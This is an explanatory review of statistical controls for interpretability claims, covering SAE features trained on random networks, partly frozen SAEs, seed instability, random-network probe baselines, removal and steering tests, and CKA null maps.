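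Covariance describes how much the activations vary in each direction, but it doesn't capture clusters or rare, strong signals. A random mixture of hundreds of activations has no simple meaning and may affect a model differently from a feature that is inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few.

### Features matched on firing rate

Researchers can compare a feature with other real features from the same SAE that fire about as often and as strongly but have no special relation to the concept. Without this matching, the feature may seem important only because it is more active than the controls.

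Zhang and colleagues used this control when they tested how removing brain-aligned features affected performance. In Qwen3-Omni, removing 98 of these features lowered accuracy on OmniBench, a test with questions about images and sound, from 61.3% to 51.7%. Removing 98 control features lowered it only to 60.8%. In the other two models, removing the brain-aligned features reduced performance hardly any more than removing the controls.

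Zhang and colleagues' own checks show that they did not fully match the controls to the brain-aligned features in activity. The features came from seven brain networks, and matching failed in every model for two of them, where the brain-aligned features were between 1.6 and 7 times as active as their controls. They left both networks out of their main test of brain prediction, but their accuracy test used all 98 features. They also matched activity averaged over short stretches of video, and the controls were less active on individual tokens. Some of the nine-point difference may therefore arise because removing the brain-aligned features removed more activation than removing the controls did.

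### Decoy concepts, randomised models and partly frozen SAEs

A test with decoy concepts keeps the network and its features fixed and replaces the human concept they are compared with. Random groups of words are suitable decoys for "legal text" only if they are as frequent as the legal vocabulary and as concentrated in particular documents. If a feature matches many such decoys as well as it matches "legal text", responding to a few clustered words is enough to explain its score. But decoys only reproduce the properties their designer thought of. Contracts also have long sentences and numbered clauses, and a feature that responds to those would score higher on "legal text" than on decoys made from words alone.

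Label shuffles, random directions and decoys leave the trained network in place, so they can't show that training produced the match. Comparing the trained network with a randomised model can show this, although the trained network may have learned something that merely accompanies legal text. The comparison also needs a score that remains meaningful in an untrained network. Nadaf rejected using this control with a gradient-based measurement because random weights make gradients larger by orders of magnitude, so the result would reflect the numerical behaviour of a broken network.

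An SAE with frozen random parts tests the other stage of learning, the training of the SAE itself. The researcher keeps the trained network but freezes some of the SAE's parameters, such as its feature directions, at their random starting values and trains only the rest. If this SAE matches concepts as well as a fully trained one, the score is no evidence that the fully trained SAE has found the directions the network uses. The network may still have learned a concept such as legal text, because its activations could make that text so easy to distinguish that even random directions detect it.

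## Experiments with random networks and random features

Heap and colleagues ran the randomised-model comparison on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on random versions of them, had a language model label the features, and compared the label scores. In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones.

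### Labelling the features of random networks

Heap and colleagues made random networks in three ways:

- Step 0 uses the weights that the model had before its first training step.
- Full re-randomisation replaces every weight matrix with random numbers that have the mean and variance of the trained matrix.
- Partial re-randomisation does the same but keeps the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network.

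Re-randomising preserves the overall size of the trained weights, which can differ greatly from their size at step 0. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which labelling ought to fail. They took the trained model and gave every token a fresh noise embedding each time it occurred, so "court" entered the network as a different list of numbers in every sentence.

Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and 32 features fired on each token. Heap and colleagues drew 100 features at random from every SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and tested the descriptions with fuzzing, scored by AUROC. In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Random networks scored relatively low at the smallest size, and the gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the models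 grew.

The random networks were also closer to the trained model than to the noise control on measures of reconstruction. The pattern held when the researchers trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues also trained a deliberately poor SAE, with only twice as many features as dimensions and four features firing per token. It reconstructed activations much worse than the standard SAE, but its labels scored about as well, which casts doubt on the label score itself.

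A sample of 100 features can't rule out a small difference. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.02. Heap and colleagues claim only that the averages are similar, and say that trained models may still contain features that random ones lack.

### How far a feature spreads over tokens

The features themselves looked different. In a Pythia model at step 0, one feature fired on "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. In a fully re-randomised model, another fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The explainer described the "Stark" feature as firing on nouns for people or bodies with authority. That sounds like a concept, but the examples share only a string of letters.

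To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the examples that activate a feature most strongly and computed the share $p_t$ of the total activation that falls on each distinct token $t$. The spread is the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

With logarithms to base 2, a feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3.

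In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers respond less to particular words. In random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The rise in trained models is consistent with *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), which looked in GPT-2 Small for features that respond to one word and its variants, and found 91% of them in the first layer.

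High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is good, because the noise control had high entropy throughout, with features that fired on many tokens for no describable reason. Entropy is more informative when combined with the label score. In random networks, the more tokens a feature fired on, the worse its description tended to fit. In the trained model this relation was weaker, and some features fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. Those features most plausibly come from training.

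Averaging scores over all features hides the ones that track a topic. Suppose that 70 of 100 features in a trained network each track one token and 30 track a topic, and that every label scores 0.8. A random network with 100 single-token features whose labels also score 0.8 has the same average. A researcher can tell the two networks apart by reporting the score and entropy of each feature instead of only the average.

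### Structure that comes from the text

Random networks can yield sensible features because their input is already structured. Most words are absent from most passages, and each word enters the network with the same embedding wherever it occurs. Heap and colleagues show with a short calculation that a random layer can pass this structure on. Suppose that an input is a combination of a few features from a large set, plus noise:

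$$\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

Here the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and $\mathbf{z}$ records which features are present and how strongly. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the sparse vector $\mathbf{z}$ is the same. An SAE trained on the output could therefore learn the same features as one trained on the input. If one entry of $\mathbf{z}$ represents the word "plaintiff", a random layer won't necessarily remove it.

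Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which the calculation leaves out. Heap and colleagues therefore generated inputs from 512 known features in 256 dimensions and passed them through a small random network. At the same reconstruction quality, SAEs represented the structured inputs much more sparsely than Gaussian noise. This difference was much smaller after the random network, apparently because the network made even noise look more like a sum of a few features. Random networks may therefore add apparent structure as well as preserve existing structure, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

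Labelling failed in the noise control, which had no consistent tokens. This suggests that consistent tokens matter for the labels, but the control used trained weights, so it doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations.

If the structure comes from the text, a match between a random network's "plaintiff" feature and legal text reflects a property of the text and is not evidence of what networks learn in training.

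Two earlier studies did find differences between trained and random networks. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that automatic label scores distinguished trained from random one-layer language models well, which is consistent with the larger gap in the smallest Pythia model. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on chess-playing models and found that SAEs recovered meaningful structure from the games considerably better from trained models than from random ones.

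Heap and colleagues attribute the chess result to the data. In language, a rare word often expresses a rare concept, so a feature for the word is also roughly a feature for the concept. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others at once, needn't be rare or correspond to any single symbol in the input. It depends on the positions of several pieces, so a network has to compute it. If this explanation is right, researchers who want to know what a language model learned should test concepts that no single word identifies, such as "contains a legal threat" rather than "legal text".

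Another response is that the labelling pipeline partly explains the results. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* attributes this view to Adam Karvonen and other interpretability researchers, who accepted the results. The account is second-hand, but the point is reasonable, because predicting where a feature fires is easy when the answer is one word. It doesn't make the scores more trustworthy, though, since researchers use the same pipeline to support claims about trained models.

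### The dead salmon test for probes

Probes have the same problem. In a small demonstration, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and averages each sentence's activations over its tokens. It then correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Several correlations have p-values below 0.05, and a simple probe predicts the sentiment better than chance. The correlations would probably no longer be significant after a correction for the number of tests. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because the averaged activations still reflect which words the sentence contains, and a probe can learn that "awful" indicates a negative review.

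The paper therefore compares the trained network with 100 random versions of it, fitting a new probe to each. The p-value is calculated as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels.

For sentiment, the researchers used 1,000 sentences. Every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The gap was larger in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. According to the paper, this does not mean that the other layers lack grammatical information. Much of that information is present in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so the test measures what the trained layers add.

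In a third test, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. Using the embeddings alone, it explained about 45% of the variance. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while trained layers raised it slightly above the random baseline, with a statistically clear difference by the last layer. But the random baseline kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison tests only the layers above them. Testing whether Pythia learned any geography at all would require randomising the embeddings too, because the 45% may itself be a result of training.

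### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability needs more than an extra baseline. In its proposal, an explanation is an estimate, like a drug's measured effect in a trial, and the researcher must state what it estimates. This takes three choices: which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure a wrong answer. The quality of an explanation $e$ is then its average error over the questions $q$:

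$$\text{error}(e) = \sum_q w_q \, d\big(a_q,\ \hat{a}_q(e)\big)$$

Here $a_q$ is the network's true answer to question $q$, $\hat{a}_q(e)$ is the answer explanation $e$ predicts, $d$ measures the difference between them, and $w_q$ is the fraction of the time that question $q$ comes up. For a feature label, the questions might be whether the feature fires on particular passages, the admissible explanations might be a list of 1,000 concepts, and each wrong prediction might count as one error.

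Writing down the choices helps researchers see what they have left out. If even the best concept has a high error, the list of concepts probably contains no good description. Each score needs an uncertainty range, and if several explanations tie for the lowest error, the researcher should report all of them.

The paper illustrates such a tie with a tiny network. Its input is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only $A$ reproduces the output perfectly, as does one with only $B$, and the two are equally simple, so preferring simpler circuits does not break the tie. However, if someone sets $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, which the circuit with only $B$ fails to predict. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, leaving the explanation that includes both nodes.

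This framework doesn't stop researchers from choosing questions that favour their preferred explanation. The paper acknowledges this and recommends only that they report the choice. It also exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them. Computing time is a further obstacle for SAEs. A test with 20 random networks can reach a p-value of 1/21, or just under 0.05. This takes little compute for probes, but a separate SAE must be trained on each random network. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor for each of their SAEs, so 20 of them would take ten days.

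### Recovering features that are known to exist

Korznikov and colleagues kept the network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 feature directions at random in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. Then they trained four SAE designs with exactly 3,200 features and the correct number active at a time, two numbers that researchers don't know for a real model.

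When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned feature.

In real text, some features are far more common than others. When Korznikov and colleagues varied the feature frequencies from about one in 16 activations to one in 300,000, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

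The distribution of frequencies explains how an SAE can recover the features so poorly and still reconstruct the data fairly well. By a short calculation, the most common 8% of the features account for about 55% of all firings. An SAE that finds only these captures more than half of what it has to reconstruct, and it can approximate much of the rest with mixtures of directions, since the 3,200 features share only 100 dimensions.

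Because real features tend to occur together and the artificial ones were independent, Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features. TopK again recovered the features best, but its advantage may not carry over to language models. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, partly random versions of TopK performed about as well relative to the trained version as partly random versions of the other designs did relative to theirs.

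### Partly random SAEs on a real model

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three kinds that they had restricted:

- In a frozen decoder, the feature directions stay at their random starting values, and the SAE learns only when each feature fires.
- In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction may move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
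- In a frozen encoder, the random starting values fix which pattern in the activations each feature responds to, and the SAE learns the firing thresholds and the directions.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 features firing per token. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features of each SAE, then used each description to predict whether the feature fires on a passage. The feature fired on half of the passages, so guessing would score 0.5. In the probing test, the researchers picked the feature whose average activation differed most between passages with and without a concept, and trained a classifier on that feature alone. The editing test measured whether changing features could alter one fact and leave others intact. For example, an edit should change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but keep the language as French.

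In the paper's summary, the partly random SAEs score 0.87 on interpretability (against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs), 0.69 on probing (against 0.72) and 0.73 on editing (against 0.72). The probing score comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. The 0.87 isn't labelled with a baseline, but the detailed results list 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder. The table shows the other scores for the BatchTopK design, averaged over three training runs.

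| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No partly random SAE matches the trained one on every test. Picking the best baseline separately for each test is another search for a maximum, so it makes random parts look better than any single baseline does. Across two models, two SAE designs and several kinds of random start, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons can't establish that the SAEs perform equally well, because each condition had only three runs.

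The editing scores also need a baseline. They average how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The test barely distinguishes a working SAE from a broken one in that model, so small gaps there mean little. Against the 0.5 baseline, the frozen decoder's 0.55 in Gemma also looks close to failure.

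The probing results are the strongest evidence against the usual interpretation of a concept match. A single feature of the frozen decoder, whose direction was random, beat guessing by 0.19, compared with 0.22 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the number of features alone can inflate this score, because some of 73,728 features will line up with almost any concept.

### What a frozen decoder leaves free to learn

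In an SAE with a frozen decoder, only the feature directions are random. The encoder is still trained on real activations and learns when each feature should fire. Label scores and probing depend only on when features fire, so an encoder that learned to detect legal passages would do well on both tests even if the feature's direction were arbitrary. A good score for this baseline therefore shows that the test doesn't depend on learned directions, but it can't show that the SAE has learned nothing about the concept.

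The frozen encoder is a stricter baseline for labels because it can't learn what each feature responds to. It did worse, with about 30% of its BatchTopK features scoring above 0.7 for interpretability. That is still a considerable share for features fixed at random, and they are probably readable because of the trained network and the text.

Korznikov and colleagues make the stronger claim that an SAE with a soft-frozen decoder must rely on nearly random directions with tiny adjustments. They base this on their calculation that the chance of a given meaningful direction lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below $10^{-315}$.

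The calculation rules out close alignment, but a cosine of 0.8 with the starting value still allows more than a tiny adjustment. A direction that keeps this cosine can also reach a cosine of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a meaningful direction perpendicular to its starting value. The best of 73,728 random directions in this space would typically reach only 0.09, so the soft-frozen decoder may well have learned a good deal.

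A further experiment partly addresses this objection. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which leaves room for only 0.31, probing fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The scores fell so little under such a tight restriction that they must depend little on where the directions point. But 0.31 is still more than three times the chance level, so only the fully frozen decoder removes learned directions. That decoder failed the editing test.

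Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than a rejection of SAEs. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and checking the gap in scores on each measure separately. Requiring a clear gap is the most useful part of this advice, because a high score means little if a baseline with random parts comes within 0.03 of it.

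### Features that change with the random seed

An SAE with no frozen parts also starts from random values, and these affect which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. In an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features also appeared with a different seed.

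The figure depends on what counts as the same feature. A feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose decided whether two SAEs share a feature in three steps:

1. They paired every feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other, so that the average cosine between encoder directions was as high as possible.
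2. They repeated the pairing with the decoder directions.
3. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

This definition is strict, but the results barely depend on the pairing method. Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour, even when several features had the same one, gave almost the same share. Chance can't explain the shared features either. In Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features in 768 dimensions, the closest of that many random directions to a given feature would typically have a cosine similarity of 0.14 with it.

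SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in no other run. Larger SAEs shared fewer features, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with the classic training objective were more stable than TopK SAEs. This complicates the choice of design, because TopK SAEs recovered artificial features best.

Features that appeared in only one run were harder to describe on average, but some had excellent descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its assigned partner under the other seed had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a vague description that scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair to illustrate the contrast, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a researcher with only the second SAE could have looked for the concept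 and wrongly concluded that the network didn't represent it.

A feature that fails to recur needn't be a spurious match. One run might divide legal text into contracts and judgments, and another by country, and both divisions could accurately describe the activations. But this disagreement weakens the claim that the network itself contains a unit for contracts. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

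Recurrence can also be spurious if the runs aren't independent. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) matched features between SAEs on neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the team at Google DeepMind that all of those SAEs had started from the same random seed, and they suspect that the good matches depended on this. Their suspicion is plausible, because if two features each keep a cosine of 0.8 with a common starting direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.64.

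Later studies have found more agreement in particular settings. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an SAE with just 15 features on a reasoning model, using five seeds, and on average 93.3% of the features matched between runs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that the overall properties of its SAEs hardly changed across three seeds, although individual features did change. Conclusions about an SAE as a whole may therefore hold even when labels for individual features are unreliable.

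Other work suggests that checking whether features recur across training runs could expose failures that the usual scores miss. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every measure of stability with the value expected from random feature directions. With limited computing power, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of the random value.

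*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) repeated the comparison of trained and random networks on GPT-2. Labels for the random network again achieved high detection scores, but its features did not recur across seeds. Recurrence therefore separated the two networks more clearly than average label scores did in Pythia. The lack of recurrence is somewhat at odds with the idea that random networks mainly yield single-token features, since common tokens should attract a feature in every run. Different runs may have covered different tokens, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the SAEs in the paper's main setting had 16,384 features. Checking which tokens each run covered would test that explanation.

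## Testing a match by what should follow from it

A feature can beat every null model and recur with every random seed, yet have no effect on later layers, or an effect unrelated to its label. A consequence test can reveal this by checking a prediction that follows from the label but wasn't used to choose it. For example, removing a "legal text" feature should harm the model's performance on legal text in particular. Klotz and colleagues tested a consequence on the input side by editing one attribute of a picture and checking whether the matched features responded.

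### Three acceptance rates

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* distinguishes a descriptive test $G$, such as a match score above a threshold, from a consequence test $H$. Each equals 1 if a candidate $c$ passes and 0 if it fails. With $\mathcal{V}$ as a set of nulls and $\mathcal{P}$ as a set of known positives, the paper defines three rates:

$$\text{NAR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{V}}G(c) \qquad \text{PAR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{P}}G(c) \qquad \text{CAR} = \Pr\left[H(c)=1 \mid G(c)=1,\ c\notin\mathcal{V}\right]$$

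The null acceptance rate (NAR) is the share of nulls that pass the descriptive test, and the positive acceptance rate (PAR) is the share of genuine cases that pass it. Among the real candidates that pass the descriptive test, the consequence agreement rate (CAR) is the share that the consequence test also supports.

An example from physics shows why the first two belong together. A common test of a simplified description of a physical system is whether the current values of its variables predict their future values. A description that sets every variable to zero passes perfectly, because zero stays zero, and it passed on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems. On artificial systems with known answers, the test accepted 47 of 72 nulls, a NAR of 0.65. Also requiring the description to preserve some measurements chosen in advance reduced this to 0 of 72, and the test still accepted all 24 genuine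 descriptions.

A low NAR and a high PAR don't determine the CAR, because the researcher built the nulls and known positives, while the CAR is about candidates whose status is unknown.

### Removing enriched features

The paper measured all of this for SAE features in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, with two layers from each. The experiment had six steps:

1. Train a TopK SAE for each layer on 60% of the text.
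2. On another 20%, find the next token that is most enriched among each feature's firings, counting only tokens that occur at least 60 times. The descriptive test accepts an enrichment above four.
3. Apply the same test to four nulls per layer: a random direction, the most enriched feature's direction with its numbers scrambled, the same direction with noise added, and a feature that almost never fires.
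4. Take the 150 most enriched features from each layer, 600 in all.
5. On the last 20% of the text, subtract each feature's contribution from the activations and measure how much worse the model predicts the feature's token and everything else.
6. Repeat step 5 with three control features for each enriched one. They come from the same SAE and fire about as often and as strongly, but have different top tokens.

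All 16 nulls failed the enrichment test, so the NAR was 0. They were easy to reject, as the paper acknowledges. The noisy copies had an enrichment of at most 1.2, while the features they came from had at least 137. In an earlier run that defined concepts differently, one noisy copy reached 69 and passed.

The removal test in step 5 uses the score

$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{SE}\left[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}\right]}$$

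where $\Delta L_C$ is the rise in prediction loss where the feature's token comes next, $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is the rise elsewhere, and SE is the standard error of the difference. A feature's label has support if $S_f$ exceeds 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ is positive. If removal raises the loss by 0.30 on the token and 0.02 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10, the score is 2.8 and the label passes.

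| Layer | Features tested | Labels supported | Controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

Over all 405 features, removal supported 45% of the labels (95% confidence interval 29% to 58%) and 0.5% of the matched controls. The control rate is slightly too low for a fair comparison, because a majority of the three controls had to pass, while each enriched feature needed only one pass. Using only the first control gives a rate of 2%, about what would be expected by chance at a threshold of 1.96, and still leaves a gap of 43 percentage points.

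The other 195 features could not be tested, four because they had no suitable control and 191 because their tokens were too rare in the last part of the text. Of those 191 features, 118 shared a single token, the "send" in "Townsend". It occurred 140 times in the labelling data, all in one article, and never in the test data. If the untestable features count as failures, support falls to 0.31. Leaving them out seems fairer, since they were about as enriched as the rest and nobody knows whether they would have passed. But 118 labels were based on one article, which is a good reason to test labels on other documents.

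The researchers wrote down the main comparison before their first run with matched controls. After seeing that run's result, they changed how they split the data, defined a concept and removed a feature. The result before these changes was already 0.46 against 0.07, so the conclusion probably doesn't depend on them.

### What the positive controls could detect

A label can fail the removal test because it is wrong or because the test missed a real effect. To find out how often the test misses real effects, the researchers removed directions that should matter. For each token, they computed the gradient of its logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. The gradient is the direction in which a small step raises that score the most.

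In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of the gradient directions and supported 40% of the enriched features' labels. If it detected real features equally well, about 44% of the labels would be right (0.40 / 0.90). The true share could be higher, because the researchers chose the gradient directions for their strong influence on the token, and the test may miss weaker effects.

The positive controls failed in Pythia-410M. In layer 8, removing the gradient direction hurt the chosen token less than other tokens in 93% of cases. One possible reason is that removal hurts the token only if the activation already points along the gradient, and helps it if the activation points the other way. The test could still detect some effects in that layer, where it supported 42% of the enriched features. But without a working positive control, we can't tell how many real effects it missed.

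The researchers also tried the opposite intervention, switching features on where they are normally inactive. This supported 0.65 of the 405 labels, including 100 of the 222 that removal had not supported. Counting either intervention as support gives 0.70. The higher figure is harder to interpret because this experiment had no matched controls. Injecting almost any feature might promote some tokens, and a label with two chances to pass will pass more often by luck. Still, the 100 additional labels suggest that a feature can promote a token without the model depending on it.

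### A similarity score that ignores the map

The same paper has an example in which the descriptive test does accept nulls. The researchers fitted a linear map $W$ from the activations of one Pythia model to those of another and asked whether it was a genuine correspondence. Their descriptive test accepted a map if it explained more than half the variance of the second model's activations on new text ($R^2 > 0.5$), or if the linear CKA between the two models exceeded 0.5. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and the averages subtracted, linear CKA is

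$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The map $W$ appears nowhere in this formula. Suppose two models each have one direction for legality and another for formality, with identical activations. Their CKA is 1. A researcher could propose a map that sends legality to formality and formality to legality, and the CKA would still be 1.

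The experiment included a null of this kind, which applied a random rotation after the fitted map. The table gives medians over four pairs of models and layers.

| Proposed map | $R^2$ | CKA | Pairs passing the descriptive test | Agreement of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| Fitted map, randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | −0.01 |
| Shuffled pairings | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 |
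| Gaussian target with the same covariance | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 |
| Map fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.01 |
| Randomly initialised target | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |

The rotated map's $R^2$ is about the −1 one would expect, because a prediction as long as the true activation but perpendicular to it has twice the squared error of predicting the average. Yet it passed for three of the four pairs because its CKA was unchanged. In total, 12 of the 20 null evaluations passed.

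The last column comes from the consequence test. The researchers changed the first model's activation at one position, carried the change through the map into the second model, and checked whether both models' predictions shifted the same way. They did this 480 times per pair. The shifts correlated at 0.80 for the fitted map and at about zero for every null. Similarly, in protein models, 12 of 15 null evaluations passed the descriptive test but none passed the intervention.

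The experiment doesn't discredit CKA as a measure of overall similarity between two spaces. But CKA was never designed to check a particular map between them, and their similarity shouldn't be treated as evidence for one. With $R^2$ alone, only two of the 20 null evaluations would have passed.

The intervention also needed null controls. An earlier version overwrote the activations at every position with a single average, which pushed both models towards the same common words. Their predictions then shifted together regardless of the map, and a control with random tokens scored 0.70, higher than the genuine map's 0.39.

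### Single-token features and controls matched on cosine

A feature for one word is the simplest to test by its consequences, because the label leaves little room for interpretation. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* collected such features from six models and three families of SAE. The removal tests used features whose directions point clearly towards one token's embedding. In 178 of 208 layers, removing a feature lowered its token's logit more than removing controls of similar strength did, after correction for multiple tests.

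Many of these effects are reliable but tiny. In Gemma-2-2B with one family of SAE, the median change in the logit was −0.0024, which lowers the token's odds by about 0.2% if the other logits stay the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median change was −0.37, which lowers them by about 31%. The label "Manhattan" may be accurate in both models, but removing a typical feature of this kind would noticeably affect what the model writes only in Llama.

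The way these features were chosen might also explain the damage. Removing a direction that resembles a token's embedding might lower that token's logit simply because of where the direction points, regardless of the feature's function. The researchers therefore looked for controls whose cosine with the embedding was within 0.02 of the feature's own. A typical feature had at most two such controls in Gemma-2-2B and none in the four Llama layers they examined. They used the five nearest features instead, although the typical gap in cosine was 0.18 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama.

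The single-token features still did significantly more damage than the controls in eight of nine layers. In Gemma, the 315 controls that did match closely had a median effect of almost zero, which counts against the geometric explanation there. The evidence from Llama is weaker. In layer 1, removing a single-token feature lowered the logit by 1.91 on average, and removing a control lowered it by 1.32. These controls were far from matching but reproduced about 70% of the effect, so closer ones might have reproduced more.

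The result also depends on the SAE. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, two SAEs each have a feature for the token "al", as in "et al." Removing one feature lowers the logit by 0.38, and removing the other lowers it by 2.72. A researcher who switches to another SAE therefore has to repeat the test.

### A label for when a feature fires

Steering tests a feature's label by adding a multiple $c$ of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a feature in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct that they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it fired most on sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Adding more of the feature should produce more disclaimers if the label is right, but it produced fewer. The share of answers to questions about the model's identity that contained a disclaimer fell from 87.5% without steering to 34.4% at $c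 = 500$ and zero at $c = 1{,}000$.

At a steering strength of 500, the model replaced the disclaimers with musings about contemplation and introspection. The label had described when the feature fires, but not the effect of amplifying it. But only 12 of the 96 answers at this strength were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 without steering, so some of the change may be damage caused by the steering.

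A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gives cleaner evidence. Steering it by −200 lowered the disclaimer rate from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from its label, and left 88.9% of the answers intact. But it also raised the share of answers written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, so the label seems incomplete rather than wrong in Gemma.

These two cases don't show how many labels have this problem, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen give no estimate. They screened 50 features in Qwen and found no other coherent switch, but the text was already repetitive at the strengths that changed Qwen's style.

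### Interventions outside the normal range

The steering vector at $c = 500$ was about a third as long as a typical activation in Qwen. A push that large can change the text for reasons unrelated to the label. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a "metaphysical questions" feature strongly, philosophical vocabulary almost vanished, but 88.9% of the outputs were word loops or nonsense. Random directions that distorted the activations as much as their strongest steering also cut the variety of words by about a third. A drop in the expected behaviour is therefore evidence only if the text stays coherent and a random push of the same size doesn't cause the same drop.

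Removing a feature is gentler, but it can also create an activation that no text would produce, such as the activation for a court judgment with its legal component missing. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that common interventions often push activations outside their normal range. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but it can also switch on dormant pathways that produce the expected answer in a way the model never normally would. The paper offers no general method for telling which has happened.

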